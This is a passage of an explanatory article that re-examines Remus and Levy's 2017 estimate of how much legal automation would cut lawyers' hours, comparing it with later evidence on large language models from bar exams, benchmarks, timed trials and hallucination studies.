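# How Dana Remus and Frank Levy's 2017 estimate of legal automation held up after large language models

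## What Remus and Levy estimated in 2017, and how

Legal automation is the use of software for work that lawyers would otherwise do, such as sorting documents for a lawsuit, searching past cases or filling in a standard contract. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) estimated that lawyers' hours would fall by about 13 percent if large American law firms immediately adopted all the legal technology then available. Because law firms are slow to take up technology, they spread the fall over five years, which made it 2.5 percent a year.

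Dana Remus was then a law professor at the University of North Carolina, specialising in legal ethics and the regulation of the profession. Frank Levy was an economist and professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They posted a draft in December 2015 and, according to the reporter Pat Murphy, made only minor revisions before the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics* took the article. The tables in *Can Robots be Lawyers?*, Legal IT Insider's summary of the draft, show the same figures for how lawyers spend their time as the published article, so the estimate was made by the end of 2015.

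Remus and Levy were responding to predictions that software would soon put lawyers out of work. In March 2011 the *New York Times* published John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software", about programs that had begun to find documents for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. Richard and Daniel Susskind went further in *The Future of the Professions* (2015), arguing that machines would take on many of the tasks of lawyers and other professionals, either on their own or operated by non-specialists. Remus and Levy objected that these forecasts lacked data on how lawyers divide their time. To show that document-review software is displacing junior lawyers, for example, a forecaster needs to know how many hours junior lawyers used to spend reviewing documents.

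### The invoices

Remus and Levy used the task framework from labour economics, treating a job as a set of tasks and asking whether a machine could do each one. The framework suits software because most programs automate part of a job and leave the rest. Levy told the *New York Times*, in a remark that Harvard Medical School reprinted, that people tend to think the whole job is finished once a machine can do one piece of the work, and that this is rarely true.

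The calculation uses two numbers for each task. The time share is the percentage of lawyers' billed hours spent on the task. The hours reduction is the percentage of that time that software removes when the amount of work is unchanged. Multiplying the two numbers for each task and adding up the results gives the percentage fall in total hours.

The time shares came from Sky Analytics, a consulting business that analyses law firms' bills for corporate clients. It gave Remus and Levy anonymised invoices from 2012 to early 2015. The 2014 invoices totalled $2.31 billion. Each invoice typically covers a short period and carries one of 114 standard billing codes, which Remus and Levy merged into 13 tasks. The data also include the size of the firm, the lawyer's years in practice, and whether the lawyer was a partner or an associate.

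The billing data exclude solo practitioners, who make up about 40 percent of practising lawyers in the United States. They also exclude contract attorneys, whom firms and clients hire for particular work, often document review. Firms also leave some of their junior associates' hours off the bill. The entries are rough, because the task codes leave room for judgement and partners sometimes change entries before sending a bill. One interviewee told Remus and Levy that clients dislike seeing large amounts of legal research on an invoice, so lawyers may record that time as something else, such as analysis and strategy. This may partly explain why research takes up only 0.5 percent of billed hours. Moving time between those two tasks doesn't change the final estimate, because Remus and Levy applied the same reduction in hours to both.

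### Thirteen tasks in three classes

Remus and Levy sorted the tasks into three classes by whether automation's effect on lawyers' hours was strong, moderate or light. They based the classes mainly on how structured each task is, meaning how far it follows a pattern that a programmer can write as rules or a statistical model can estimate from data. Rules can handle entering names in a form, for example, and a statistical model can predict the rulings of a judge who treats like cases alike. Remus and Levy spent eighteen months interviewing computer scientists, developers of legal software and practising lawyers, but they did not have measured time savings for each task, and they called their own labels "eyeball" classifications.

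| Task | Time share, firms of over 1,000 lawyers (%) | Effect class |
|---|---|---|
| Document review (for discovery) | 4.1 | Strong |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5 | Moderate |
| Document drafting | 5.0 | Moderate |
| Case administration and management | 3.7 | Moderate |
| Due diligence | 2.0 | Moderate |
| Legal research | 0.5 | Moderate |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9 | Light |
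| Legal writing | 11.4 | Light |
| Advising clients | 9.3 | Light |
| Fact investigation | 9.2 | Light |
| Other communications and interactions | 8.8 | Light |
| Negotiation | 3.0 | Light |
| Document management | 0.4 | Light |

Due diligence means checking a company's contracts and other affairs before a deal. Drafting covers contracts, wills and similar documents, while legal writing covers briefs and memos, which set out the state of the law or apply it to particular facts.

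Document review, the work in Markoff's headline, took up only 4.1 percent of billed hours. Remus and Levy thought this was probably because clients had for years been sending the work to contract attorneys and offshore suppliers. If so, the invoices leave out the lawyers who were easiest to replace. Remus and Levy thought it unlikely that software had already taken over the work before their data begin. Predictive coding, in which a program learns from a sample of documents that lawyers have marked as relevant or irrelevant, came into wide use only after a federal judge approved it in 2012, and the largest firms billed just 6 percent of their time to document review that year.

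### Where 85, 19 and 5 percent come from

The 85 percent figure for strong effects is an assumption. Lawyers still have to train the review software and check its results, and set-up costs make the software inefficient for small sets of documents. Remus and Levy deliberately chose a high figure to avoid underestimating the effect of automation.

Remus and Levy based their estimate of moderate effects on a case from banking. A large bank had a department for "exceptions", checks that need investigating because, for example, the account is closed or overdrawn or the customer has asked to stop payment. Each employee handled one kind of exception and spent much of the day searching through boxes of paper. The bank then replaced the paper with digital images and, at the same time, reorganised the department so that each employee handled every exception for a given set of accounts. Together, these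 changes cut the number of people needed for the same volume of work from 650 to 470, or 28 percent. Remus and Levy attributed two-thirds of the cut, or about 19 percentage points, to the images and the rest to the reorganisation, a split they described as "computer-friendly".

The case appears to be the one in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, a study of check imaging in two departments of a large bank. Exceptions processing was upstairs and deposit processing was downstairs. The same technology had a different result in deposit processing, where computers took over core tasks from workers with a high-school education and the remaining jobs became more specialised. In a plainer account of the research, also called *Upstairs, Downstairs* and published by the Boston Fed, the researchers stress that much depended on how managers regrouped the leftover tasks into jobs. A single percentage from one of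 these departments is weak evidence for predicting what software would do to legal strategy or contract drafting.

The 5 percent figure for light effects comes from a study of medical practices. Julia Adler-Milstein and Robert Huckman followed 42 practices for three years as they adopted electronic records. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of the records (roughly, a typical difference between one practice and another) was associated with a 5 percent rise in the services that a clinician billed per working day. Remus and Levy treated this as a 5 percent cut in hours, but the clinicians saw more patients rather than working less, because the records let them hand some services to physicians' assistants.

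The estimate also makes a small slip between productivity gains and reductions in hours. The medical figure is a productivity gain, meaning a rise in output per hour, which is always larger than the corresponding reduction in hours. If productivity rises by a fraction *g*, the same work takes 1/(1+*g*) of the original time, so hours fall by *g*/(1+*g*). A 5 percent gain therefore reduces hours by 4.8 percent, and the difference shifts the final estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. The difference matters much more for large gains. For example, the bank's 28 percent cut in staff corresponds to a productivity gain of 38 percent.

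### The sum

With the class totals that the authors print for the largest firms, the calculation runs:

4.1 × 0.85 + 39.0 × 0.19 + 56.0 × 0.05 = 3.5 + 7.4 + 2.8 = 13.7

Remus and Levy report a result of 13 percent, which they say they calculated by applying the rates to time shares for 2014. The time shares of the five moderate tasks actually add up to 39.7 percent, the total given in another of their tables, and using that figure gives 13.8 percent. The result for smaller firms is 13.5 percent. Lawyers at these firms spend more time on legal writing and less on advising clients, but both tasks are in the light class, so shifting time between them doesn't change the result.

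One row's share of the total matters more than any of these differences. Legal analysis and strategy contributes 5.4 percentage points, against 3.5 for document review, although the hours reduction for document review is more than four times as high. If Remus and Levy had put analysis and strategy in the light class, the estimate would have dropped below 10 percent. Their case for calling it moderate was thin. It rested on software that predicts judges' decisions, which they said had some ambiguous effects on employment, and on automated advice systems whose users often would not have hired a lawyer anyway.

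### Juniors and partners

Remus and Levy split the time shares by seniority to test the conventional view that computers would affect the most junior lawyers most. They reasoned that a large firm that wants to maximise its profits gives each task to the cheapest lawyer who can do it acceptably, so the division of labour is a guide to which tasks are difficult for people. They found no strong relationship between how difficult tasks are for people and how difficult they are for machines. Document review fits the conventional view, at 8.5 percent of the billed hours of associates in their first two years and 1.1 percent of partners' hours. Advising clients fits too, since it is hard to automate and partners do a lot of it. Fact investigation doesn't fit, because it is hard to automate but takes up 13.9 percent of the junior associates' time and only 6.7 percent of the partners'. It is hard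 to automate because so much of it consists of unscripted conversation.

Applying the three reductions in hours to each group separately gives a fall of 16.7 percent for the newest associates, 14.0 percent for more experienced associates and 12.1 percent for partners. The newest associates have the largest fall only because of document review. Without that task, the order reverses and partners have the largest fall (11.2 percent, against 9.4 percent for the newest associates), because they spend a larger share of their time on analysis and strategy.

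### Constant volume, spread over five years

Saving time on each task reduces total hours only if lawyers do nothing else with the time. Remus and Levy therefore made a constant-volume assumption, which is that the amount and quality of legal work do not change when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this partial equilibrium analysis because it follows one change and assumes the rest of the market stays the same. Remus and Levy acknowledged that the assumption was unrealistic in the long run but thought it plausible for the years just past, when billings at a sample of large firms had hardly grown. They also assumed that none of the technologies had already reduced lawyers' hours, which is hard to reconcile with the spread of predictive coding after 2012.

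Thirteen percent over five years is 2.6 percent a year, which Remus and Levy give as 2.5. Levy gave Murphy a rougher figure in conversation, "about 2 percent". Either figure is modest compared with talk of the end of lawyers, but not small by economic standards. U.S. nonfarm business productivity had grown by a little under 1.5 percent a year over the previous decade. If the estimate is right, demand for legal services would have to grow by at least 2.5 percent a year to keep lawyers' hours from falling.

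A reply on the blog Computational Legal Studies made two complaints. The first was that the data were several years old and covered only the work of big law firms, which is fair, and which Remus and Levy had largely conceded. The second was that 2.5 percent a year comes to 25 percent in a decade, which does not follow from their calculation. The 13 percent is the whole effect of a fixed list of technologies, so the savings stop growing once firms have adopted everything on the list. Reaching 25 percent would require developers to keep producing new time-saving software at the same rate. They may well do so, but the estimate provides no evidence either way.

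### What the estimate was for

Remus and Levy asked whether automation explained the weak market for lawyers at the time, and concluded that a surplus of lawyers explained more of it. The timing supports them, since the 250 largest American firms laid off 5,259 lawyers, about 4 percent of the total, in 2009, three years before the ruling on predictive coding. For the future, they considered only existing technology and what they could foresee in the near term. They called the analysis "admittedly linear" and accepted that it might underestimate radical innovation, but added that people who predict such innovation have some responsibility to explain their reasoning.

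The five years after publication ended in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), trained on very large amounts of text to read and write across subjects without separate training for each task. Remus and Levy's list of technologies included nothing like it. The 13 percent was not a forecast of what such models would do, so their arrival cannot by itself prove it wrong. The article's judgements about which tasks computers can handle are more open to challenge, because they looked further ahead, over "roughly the next decade", which runs to about 2027.

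### The authors since 2017

In his 2017 interview with Murphy, Levy stressed that the estimate covered only corporate work, and he expected solo practitioners to keep losing simple wills and company formations to online services. He said machine learning had suddenly made discovery work automatable, and he expected "better ways of representing language" to do the same for other areas that had so far been safe. That phrase is a fair description of language models, though he gave no date and would not guess at the state of the profession in fifty years. His next paper on the subject, *Computers and populism* (2018), moved away from lawyers and argued that the jobs AI eliminates in the near term would be mainly blue-collar and clerical.

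Remus left academia for politics and government. She was general counsel to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign and then White House Counsel until 2022, when she became a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling. Covington says she advises clients on subjects including technology, "with a focus on artificial intelligence". When Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession gave her an award in May 2023, its notice, *Honoring Dana Remus*, described the article with Levy as one of the most influential on AI and legal practice. Her later remarks on AI have been about regulation. West (2023), *Ex-White House Counsel Says AI Rules Are A Long Way Off*, reported a public conversation in November 2023 in which she said that AI legislation was still a long time coming and that public transparency about the technology would be key. Neither she nor Levy appears to have published a revised estimate.

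## Which legal tasks software can now do

Remus and Levy based their idea of a structured task on how computers work. They reasoned that nearly everything a lawyer does is processing information, and that a computer processes information by executing instructions. Software can therefore take over a task only if somebody can write instructions for what the lawyer does with the information.

Where nobody can write the rules, a statistical model may supply the instructions, as in their example of predicting how a judge will rule in malpractice cases:

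Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

Y is 1 if the plaintiff wins and 0 if the defendant does, each X is a feature of the case, and ε is the part of the outcome the features don't explain. A computer estimates the weights β from the judge's past decisions and uses them to predict the outcome of a new case. If the model fits, the judge's decisions follow a pattern, even though she may be unable to explain how she makes them.

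Even when a judge is consistent, the method can fail on cases unlike those in its training data. A model estimated only on cases with female plaintiffs may be wrong when the plaintiff is a man. Remus and Levy concluded that developers would stick to narrow tasks, where the training data can cover most of the cases the software will handle. They thought some work, above all unscripted conversation, was too complex for any set of instructions, "at least at the present time".

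### The rule applied to writing and research

Remus and Levy put legal writing in the light class. Other commentators had taken the Associated Press's automated baseball reports as a sign that automated briefs were close. Remus and Levy replied that a pitch-by-pitch feed already contains the whole game, so the software only has to choose prewritten phrases and insert the names. In a brief, the facts determine which law applies, and the law in turn determines which facts matter. The same precedent can support either side, and the writer has to separate the binding part of a decision from the court's passing remarks. They called the use of precedent "exceedingly difficult (and currently impossible)" for a computer to model.

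For legal research, Remus and Levy described Ross Intelligence, a question-answering system built on IBM's Watson. Experts first had to divide legal documents into passages and attach practice questions to each one, wording every question several ways. Trainers then put questions to the system, marked the passages it returned as right or wrong, and adjusted the model. This work had to be repeated for each area of law, and Ross at that point covered bankruptcy. A lawyer still had to decide what to look for, read the results and search again. Because the software automated only the search, Remus and Levy put legal research in the moderate class.

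### What a language model does differently

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The text supplies the right answers, so no expert has to label passages. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, which trains it to follow instructions in general. A lawyer uses the model by typing in a task and adding the relevant documents. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything that came before, including the documents. Developers can also connect the model to a search tool and let it run repeated searches, using the results of each to determine whether to run another.

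Large language models remove most of the reasons Remus and Levy gave for their classes. Developers no longer have to label examples, so they don't need to build a separate system for bankruptcy. A model that composes sentences doesn't need a feed of settled facts or a stock of phrases. It can work on a case from the papers in front of it, even if nobody trained it on similar cases. When it runs searches in a loop, it also does much of the work of choosing what to look for.

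An LLM is still a statistical model estimated from data, so it literally fits the rule. But the rule no longer separates document review from brief-writing, as it did in 2015, because a model trained on general text can attempt both. Putting legal writing, which took 11.4 percent of lawyers' time, in the moderate class would have raised the 2017 estimate by 1.6 percentage points (11.4 × 0.14).

The warning about unfamiliar cases has held up better. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, compared five models from early 2024 with a lawyer who had one year's experience. All six worked on the same consumer dispute, about an insect in a drink, and advanced law students rated the results without knowing who or what had written them. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting and spotting issues. 61 percent of the students thought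 a person had written Claude 3's case summary, while only 27 percent thought so of the lawyer's. The models did badly at legal research and frequently made things up. Indian case law is much less available online than American case law. One junior lawyer is a weak baseline, but the gap between drafting and research fits the warning.

Other reasons concern people more than information. A defence lawyer may spend hours with a defendant before the defendant trusts her enough to tell the whole story. A lawyer taking a deposition watches the witness's face to decide what to ask next. Remus and Levy noted that some clients want a lawyer's assurance, or want to be able to claim later that they acted on legal advice. Advocacy in court depends on persuading a judge or jury, and the rules against practising law without a licence are strictest there.

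Remus and Levy argued that software could not hold a conversation because that requires answering questions nobody anticipated, but LLMs now routinely do this in writing. Their argument also relied on the need for trust and for someone who can take responsibility. That need is not a technical limit, so a better model would not necessarily remove it. Court work, advising, fact investigation, negotiation and other communications take up more than two-fifths of billed hours at the largest firms, although some of that time is spent reading and writing, for example to prepare for a hearing.

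The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne similarly revised their view of the limits of automation. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), a widely cited study of which jobs computers might take over, they named creative and social intelligence among the main obstacles to automation. In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they accepted that AI had made progress in both, including in many on-screen social exchanges. They still expected in-person interactions to be hard to replace.

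### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The first widely publicised evidence that LLMs could do legal work came from the bar exam, which most American states require new lawyers to pass. Many states use the Uniform Bar Examination, which divides 400 points among 200 multiple-choice questions (200 points), six essays (120) and two performance tests (80). In the performance tests, candidates write a document such as a memo from a file of supplied materials.

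In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on all three parts of the exam. It answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68.0 percent for the average student, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests. Its total score was 297, compared with 213 for the earlier ChatGPT model. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273 at the time.

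The performance tests are the most relevant to the 2017 rule because they are set in an imaginary jurisdiction whose law may contradict real law. Candidates have to put aside what they know and work from the file. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this and were surprised that it mostly didn't.

The claim that made headlines was about rank. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10 percent of test takers, and a footnote in a draft of the Katz paper put it near the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, went looking for the source. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and the figure fits a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower. Changing the comparison group changes the rank considerably:

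| Comparison group | GPT-4, whole exam (percentile) | GPT-4, written parts (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 42nd |
| Those who passed (estimate) | 45th to 48th | 15th |

Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution for the bottom two rows, since the real distribution is not public. The multiple-choice result held up when he repeated it. He had less confidence in the written scores because two of the original researchers had marked the answers themselves, without the official marking guide or bar examiners' training. They compared the answers with sample answers whose marks were unknown. The original researchers rejected his lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

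The top-10-percent claim therefore does not hold when GPT-4 is compared with lawyers. The finding that it passed the bar exam is fairly secure, because its score was about 30 points above the passing mark in most states. But even an undisputed pass would be weak evidence that it can do a lawyer's work. As Martínez points out, the exam tests general law rather than the law of any particular state, practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions, and a model trained on so much text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with access to the books.

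### Realistic legal work in 2026

Newer tests require work closer to what a lawyer would hand in. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 research questions about American law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions around new sets of facts, and each question took about four hours of attorney time to prepare. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question. An answer counted as correct only if it met every item on the attorneys' checklist and all its citations were sound.

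Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 percent of its answers fully correct. GPT-5.5 reached 40.0 percent and the weakest model 12.6 percent. With partial credit, scores ranged from 68 to 86 percent, so most answers were largely right but still missed something. All-or-nothing marking makes a perfect answer less likely when the checklist is long. The average checklist has 9.4 items. A model that met each item with a probability of 85.4 percent (Opus 4.8's partial-credit score) would get a perfect answer only 23 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on the harder questions. The mistakes were often serious. Averaged across models, 29.5 percent of answers missed at least one of the points that the attorneys had weighted most heavily.

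Two of the results bear on the 2017 rule. Questions that required reconciling multiple or conflicting authorities had a pass rate of 20.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the rest. The models are therefore still weak at using precedent, but the task is no longer impossible for them. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the search tools and allowed only one attempt, Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9 to 8.7 percent. These models are good at finding and reading the law, but much less reliable when they have to recall it.

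Scores are lower still for complete pieces of work. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, built a test in which a model receives a client's files and must produce a finished document. In May, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, met every requirement on 7.1 percent of tasks. Each task took it about 22 minutes and cost about $51. Harvey sells products built on several models, so it has an interest in the finding that no single model is enough. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, later ran a version of the benchmark independently and got similarly low scores. Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2 percent, almost double the next best models' 7.5 percent, so such figures date quickly.

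These tests measure whether a lawyer could send out the work without reading it. A draft that fails one of nine items may still be worth having if the lawyer can find the fault quickly.

Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, client counselling and negotiation because such work has no single correct answer to mark against. The biggest task on the invoices, legal analysis and strategy, therefore goes untested. Remus and Levy gave this task a moderate label because of prediction software, which they said was often more accurate than people. The evidence for such software is poor. *Will AI transform law?*, a sceptical essay from about early 2024, cites a review of the research on predicting court decisions, a field of more than 150 papers. Only 7 percent of the papers actually made predictions. Many of the others had fed the model the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict.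 LLMs may well be useful for strategy, but for different reasons from the one given in 2017, and these benchmarks don't measure how useful they are for it.

### Why 44 percent and 13 percent are different things

The best-known attempt by economists to rate AI's reach across all occupations is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which later appeared in *Science*. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves, and asked whether an LLM could at least halve the time a person needs for each task with no loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped.

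Each task got one of three main grades. E0 means no exposure, E1 means that the LLM alone could halve the time, and E2 means that it could do so only with extra software built around it. Human raters and GPT-4 both did the grading. For each occupation, the researchers then calculated three summary measures from the shares of tasks with each grade:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which three are E1 and eight are E2, then α is 15 percent, β is 35 percent and ζ is 55 percent. In the human ratings, the averages across occupations were 14, 30 and 46 percent. In GPT-4's ratings, legal secretaries had a ζ of 100 percent, meaning that an LLM with the right software could halve the time each of their tasks takes. That rating does not mean that anyone has built the software or that the jobs will disappear.

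The raters mostly knew LLMs better than they knew the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues also found that both people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks such as negotiation and counselling. In these tasks, an LLM might help in theory but other people would have to change their habits, or human judgement is customary. Remus and Levy had put those tasks in the light class.

The figure that lawyers quote most comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists estimated in 2023 that AI could automate up to 44 percent of legal tasks, as Hemrajani reports. They also started from O*NET. They assumed that AI could perform certain work activities up to a moderate level of difficulty, then weighted the activities by their importance and complexity in each occupation. The result is an estimate of the share of work that AI might be able to do. They did not measure how much time AI saves.

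The 2017 figure of 13 percent is a fall in hours, so comparing it with 44 percent does not show that the outlook for lawyers had become three times worse. Both figures could be true of the same software. If AI could help with tasks that fill 44 percent of a lawyer's time, and cut the hours spent on those tasks by 30 percent, total hours would fall by 13 percent (0.44 × 0.30).

In the 2017 article, document review and the five tasks where software had a moderate effect take up 43.8 percent of hours at the largest firms. Counting all the time spent on tasks where software had more than a light effect would therefore have given 44 percent for the technology of 2015. The match with Goldman's number is a coincidence, but it shows how much the result depends on what is counted. Eloundou and colleagues count a task only if software at least halves the time it takes. By that test, the same technology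 would have scored about 4 percent, because only document review, with an assumed 85 percent reduction in hours, would have passed. The moderate tasks, with an assumed reduction of 19 percent, would have been excluded, although they account for more than half of the article's 13 percent estimate.

Both of the newer studies keep the task framework. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that a list of tasks may omit skills a job requires, and that some tasks depend on others. They wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs don't divide into tasks this way. Legal tasks often depend on each other. A lawyer who has read the cases herself is better prepared for the judge's questions, but an invoice that lists research and court appearances on separate lines doesn't show that connection.

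## How much time AI saves once its work is checked

A lawyer who uses an AI tool still has to write the instructions, read the output and correct it. The time saved depends mainly on how long those steps take, and hardly at all on the speed of the model. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents for legal work, estimates that the system takes about ten minutes on a matter that would take a lawyer 12.6 hours, which makes it roughly 70 times as fast. That would save 99 percent of the lawyer's hours if nobody read the result, but only about half if a lawyer spent six hours reviewing it. With that much review, a model ten times faster would save barely any more time. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* makes the same point about the legal system as a whole, where the pace of judges, lawyers and clients limits how far AI can speed things up while people stay involved.

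Remus and Levy did not base their rates of 85, 19 and 5 percent on measurements of legal work. Since 2023, several research teams have timed people doing legal tasks with and without AI, choosing at random who gets it.

### The GPT-4 trial

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first such trial in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Fifty-nine students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School each completed four assignments of the kind a junior lawyer gets. One group used GPT-4 for the complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and the contract, and the other used it for the employee handbook and the client memo. Everyone first watched about two hours of training videos. The students recorded their own time, and the researchers graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

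| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved (%) | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24.1 | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32.1 | +0.24 |
| Handbook section | 37 | 29 | 21.1 | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 11.8 | −0.07 |

Only the contract showed a statistically significant gain in quality. On the complaint and the contract, the weakest students' grades improved most, but slow and fast workers saved about the same amount of time.

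The four average times add up to 512 minutes without GPT-4 and 415 with it, a cut of 19 percent. The match with Remus and Levy's moderate rate is a coincidence. As their classes would predict, contract drafting, which they called moderate, sped up more than the memo, which counts as legal writing and so belongs in their light class. Both savings were larger than the 2017 rates (32.1 percent against 19 for contract drafting, and 11.8 against 5 for the memo). But the memo result is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 53 minutes, or roughly 2 to 22 percent, which includes the 2017 rate.

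The software also limited the students, who could paste in only two or three pages at a time but had to read four cases for the memo. Several complained about the page limit. Choi and colleagues expected specialised tools, more practice and better models to save more time, and described their results as almost certainly a lower bound.

### Newer tools saved similar time and improved the work more

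In autumn 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran a larger trial of two newer kinds of tool, which they report in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026; working paper 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI is a legal product that uses retrieval: it searches a collection of legal sources and gives the relevant passages to a language model. The participants were 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. Each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Needham 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). Law firms and the two law schools funded the trial, and the vendors supplied free access.

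Students completed five of the six tasks faster with AI. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), Vincent AI cut the time by 14 to 37 percent and o1-preview by 12 to 28 percent. The productivity gains were more widely cited. The working paper put them at 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview, while the published article gives 50 to 130 percent. A productivity gain of *g* reduces hours by *g*/(1+*g*), so the published range implies a reduction of 33 to 57 percent, well above the time cuts that the students reported.

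The conversion fails because the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes taken. A student who takes as long as before but scores 20 percent higher therefore counts as 20 percent more productive, although she has saved no time. The directly measured reductions in time are the right figures to compare with the 2017 rates.

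On that measure the newer tools did not save much more time than GPT-4, though the tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. The bigger change was in quality. On four of the six tasks, o1-preview raised scores by about 10 to 28 percent and Vincent AI by 8 to 15 percent, mostly through clearer, better organised and more professional writing. Neither tool improved the one contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement. Remus and Levy had assumed that lawyers would produce the same quality in less time. For these students, part of the benefit was better work, and they might have saved more time if they had aimed only for the old standard.

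### Reading and checking documents

Remus and Levy gave document review the 85 percent rate. The closest recent experiment concerns default judgments, which a judge grants when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, the court's attorneys have an average of four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen requirements, and the files average about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that recommends an answer on each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the original filing. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate. The time savings reached 34 percent on the requirements that took the most searching.

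That is far from 85 percent, but the two figures come from different ways of working. Discovery software saves most of the time because lawyers never open most of the documents. In the court trial, a person still made the decision on every requirement. Where the rules or the stakes make that necessary, savings of a quarter to a third look more realistic.

The time saved also depends on how a tool presents its answer. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, with AI summaries or with neither. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries on their own made no difference. This may be because a highlight sends the reader to the original text, whereas a careful reader has to check a summary against the whole document.

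Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes another 2026 trial, at Minnesota, in which about 100 students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that this group's work was 50 to 70 percent better and that they finished sooner. At the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a second memo with Gemini. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse, so a lawyer may spend extra time on AI revisions that harm a good draft.

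### From students to practising lawyers

Everyone in a trial gets the same assignment, so the volume of work is constant, as it is in the 2017 calculation. The trials are otherwise very different from work in a law firm. An experienced lawyer often starts from a document she wrote for an earlier client, which leaves less time for AI to save, but she may also spot its mistakes faster than a student would. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Worledge and colleagues cite one experiment with practising lawyers, which found substantial time savings, but it had only four participants and did not quantify any change in accuracy.

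The assignments were also simpler than real work. For the GPT-4 trial, Choi and colleagues supplied the legal elements of each claim in the complaint and the cases for the memo. Students could stop when they felt comfortable handing the work to a supervising attorney, so their times include their own checking but not the supervisor's. They received a flat $300, so they had an incentive to finish early. Lawyers who bill by the hour have an incentive to take longer, though competition and client pressure limit it.

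Nearly all the tasks involved reading and writing. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence about Remus and Levy's 5 percent rate for court appearances, negotiation, advising clients and interviewing witnesses.

### Why models invent citations

A citation to an American case follows a regular pattern of party names, volume number, abbreviated name of the law report series, page and year. A language model trained on many citations can produce a new one that looks right, but nothing confirms that the case exists unless the software looks it up. The model can invent a quotation from a real case in the same way.

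Retrieval helps because it gives the model real cases to draw on when it writes. In the trial of newer tools, the work students handed in still contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and 3 when they used Vincent AI. With 127 students doing two tasks each, that is about one for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. Needham notes that Vincent AI's total was about the same as for students working without AI.

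Even with retrieval, the search may miss the leading case or return one that a higher court has overturned, and the model may misread what it finds or fill a gap from memory. According to AI World (2026), Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI, a research product from one of the two big legal publishers, hallucinated 17 percent of the time. They counted invented cases, false statements about the law, and citations to real sources that didn't support the claim. They ran their tests in 2024, so the figure doesn't show how often current products hallucinate.

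AI tools that aren't legal research products can do worse. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had a small set of relevant briefs to work from. Problems, such as missing the finer points of the legal context, appeared in 66 percent of the answers. A lawyer can catch an invented case in a minute by searching for it, but noticing that an answer has left out an important exception takes much longer, because she has to know the law or research it herself.

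This may be why many lawyers care more about easier checking than about better accuracy. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports a survey in which 35 percent of respondents said easier verification would do most to increase their use of AI, and 21 percent named better accuracy.

### When nobody checks

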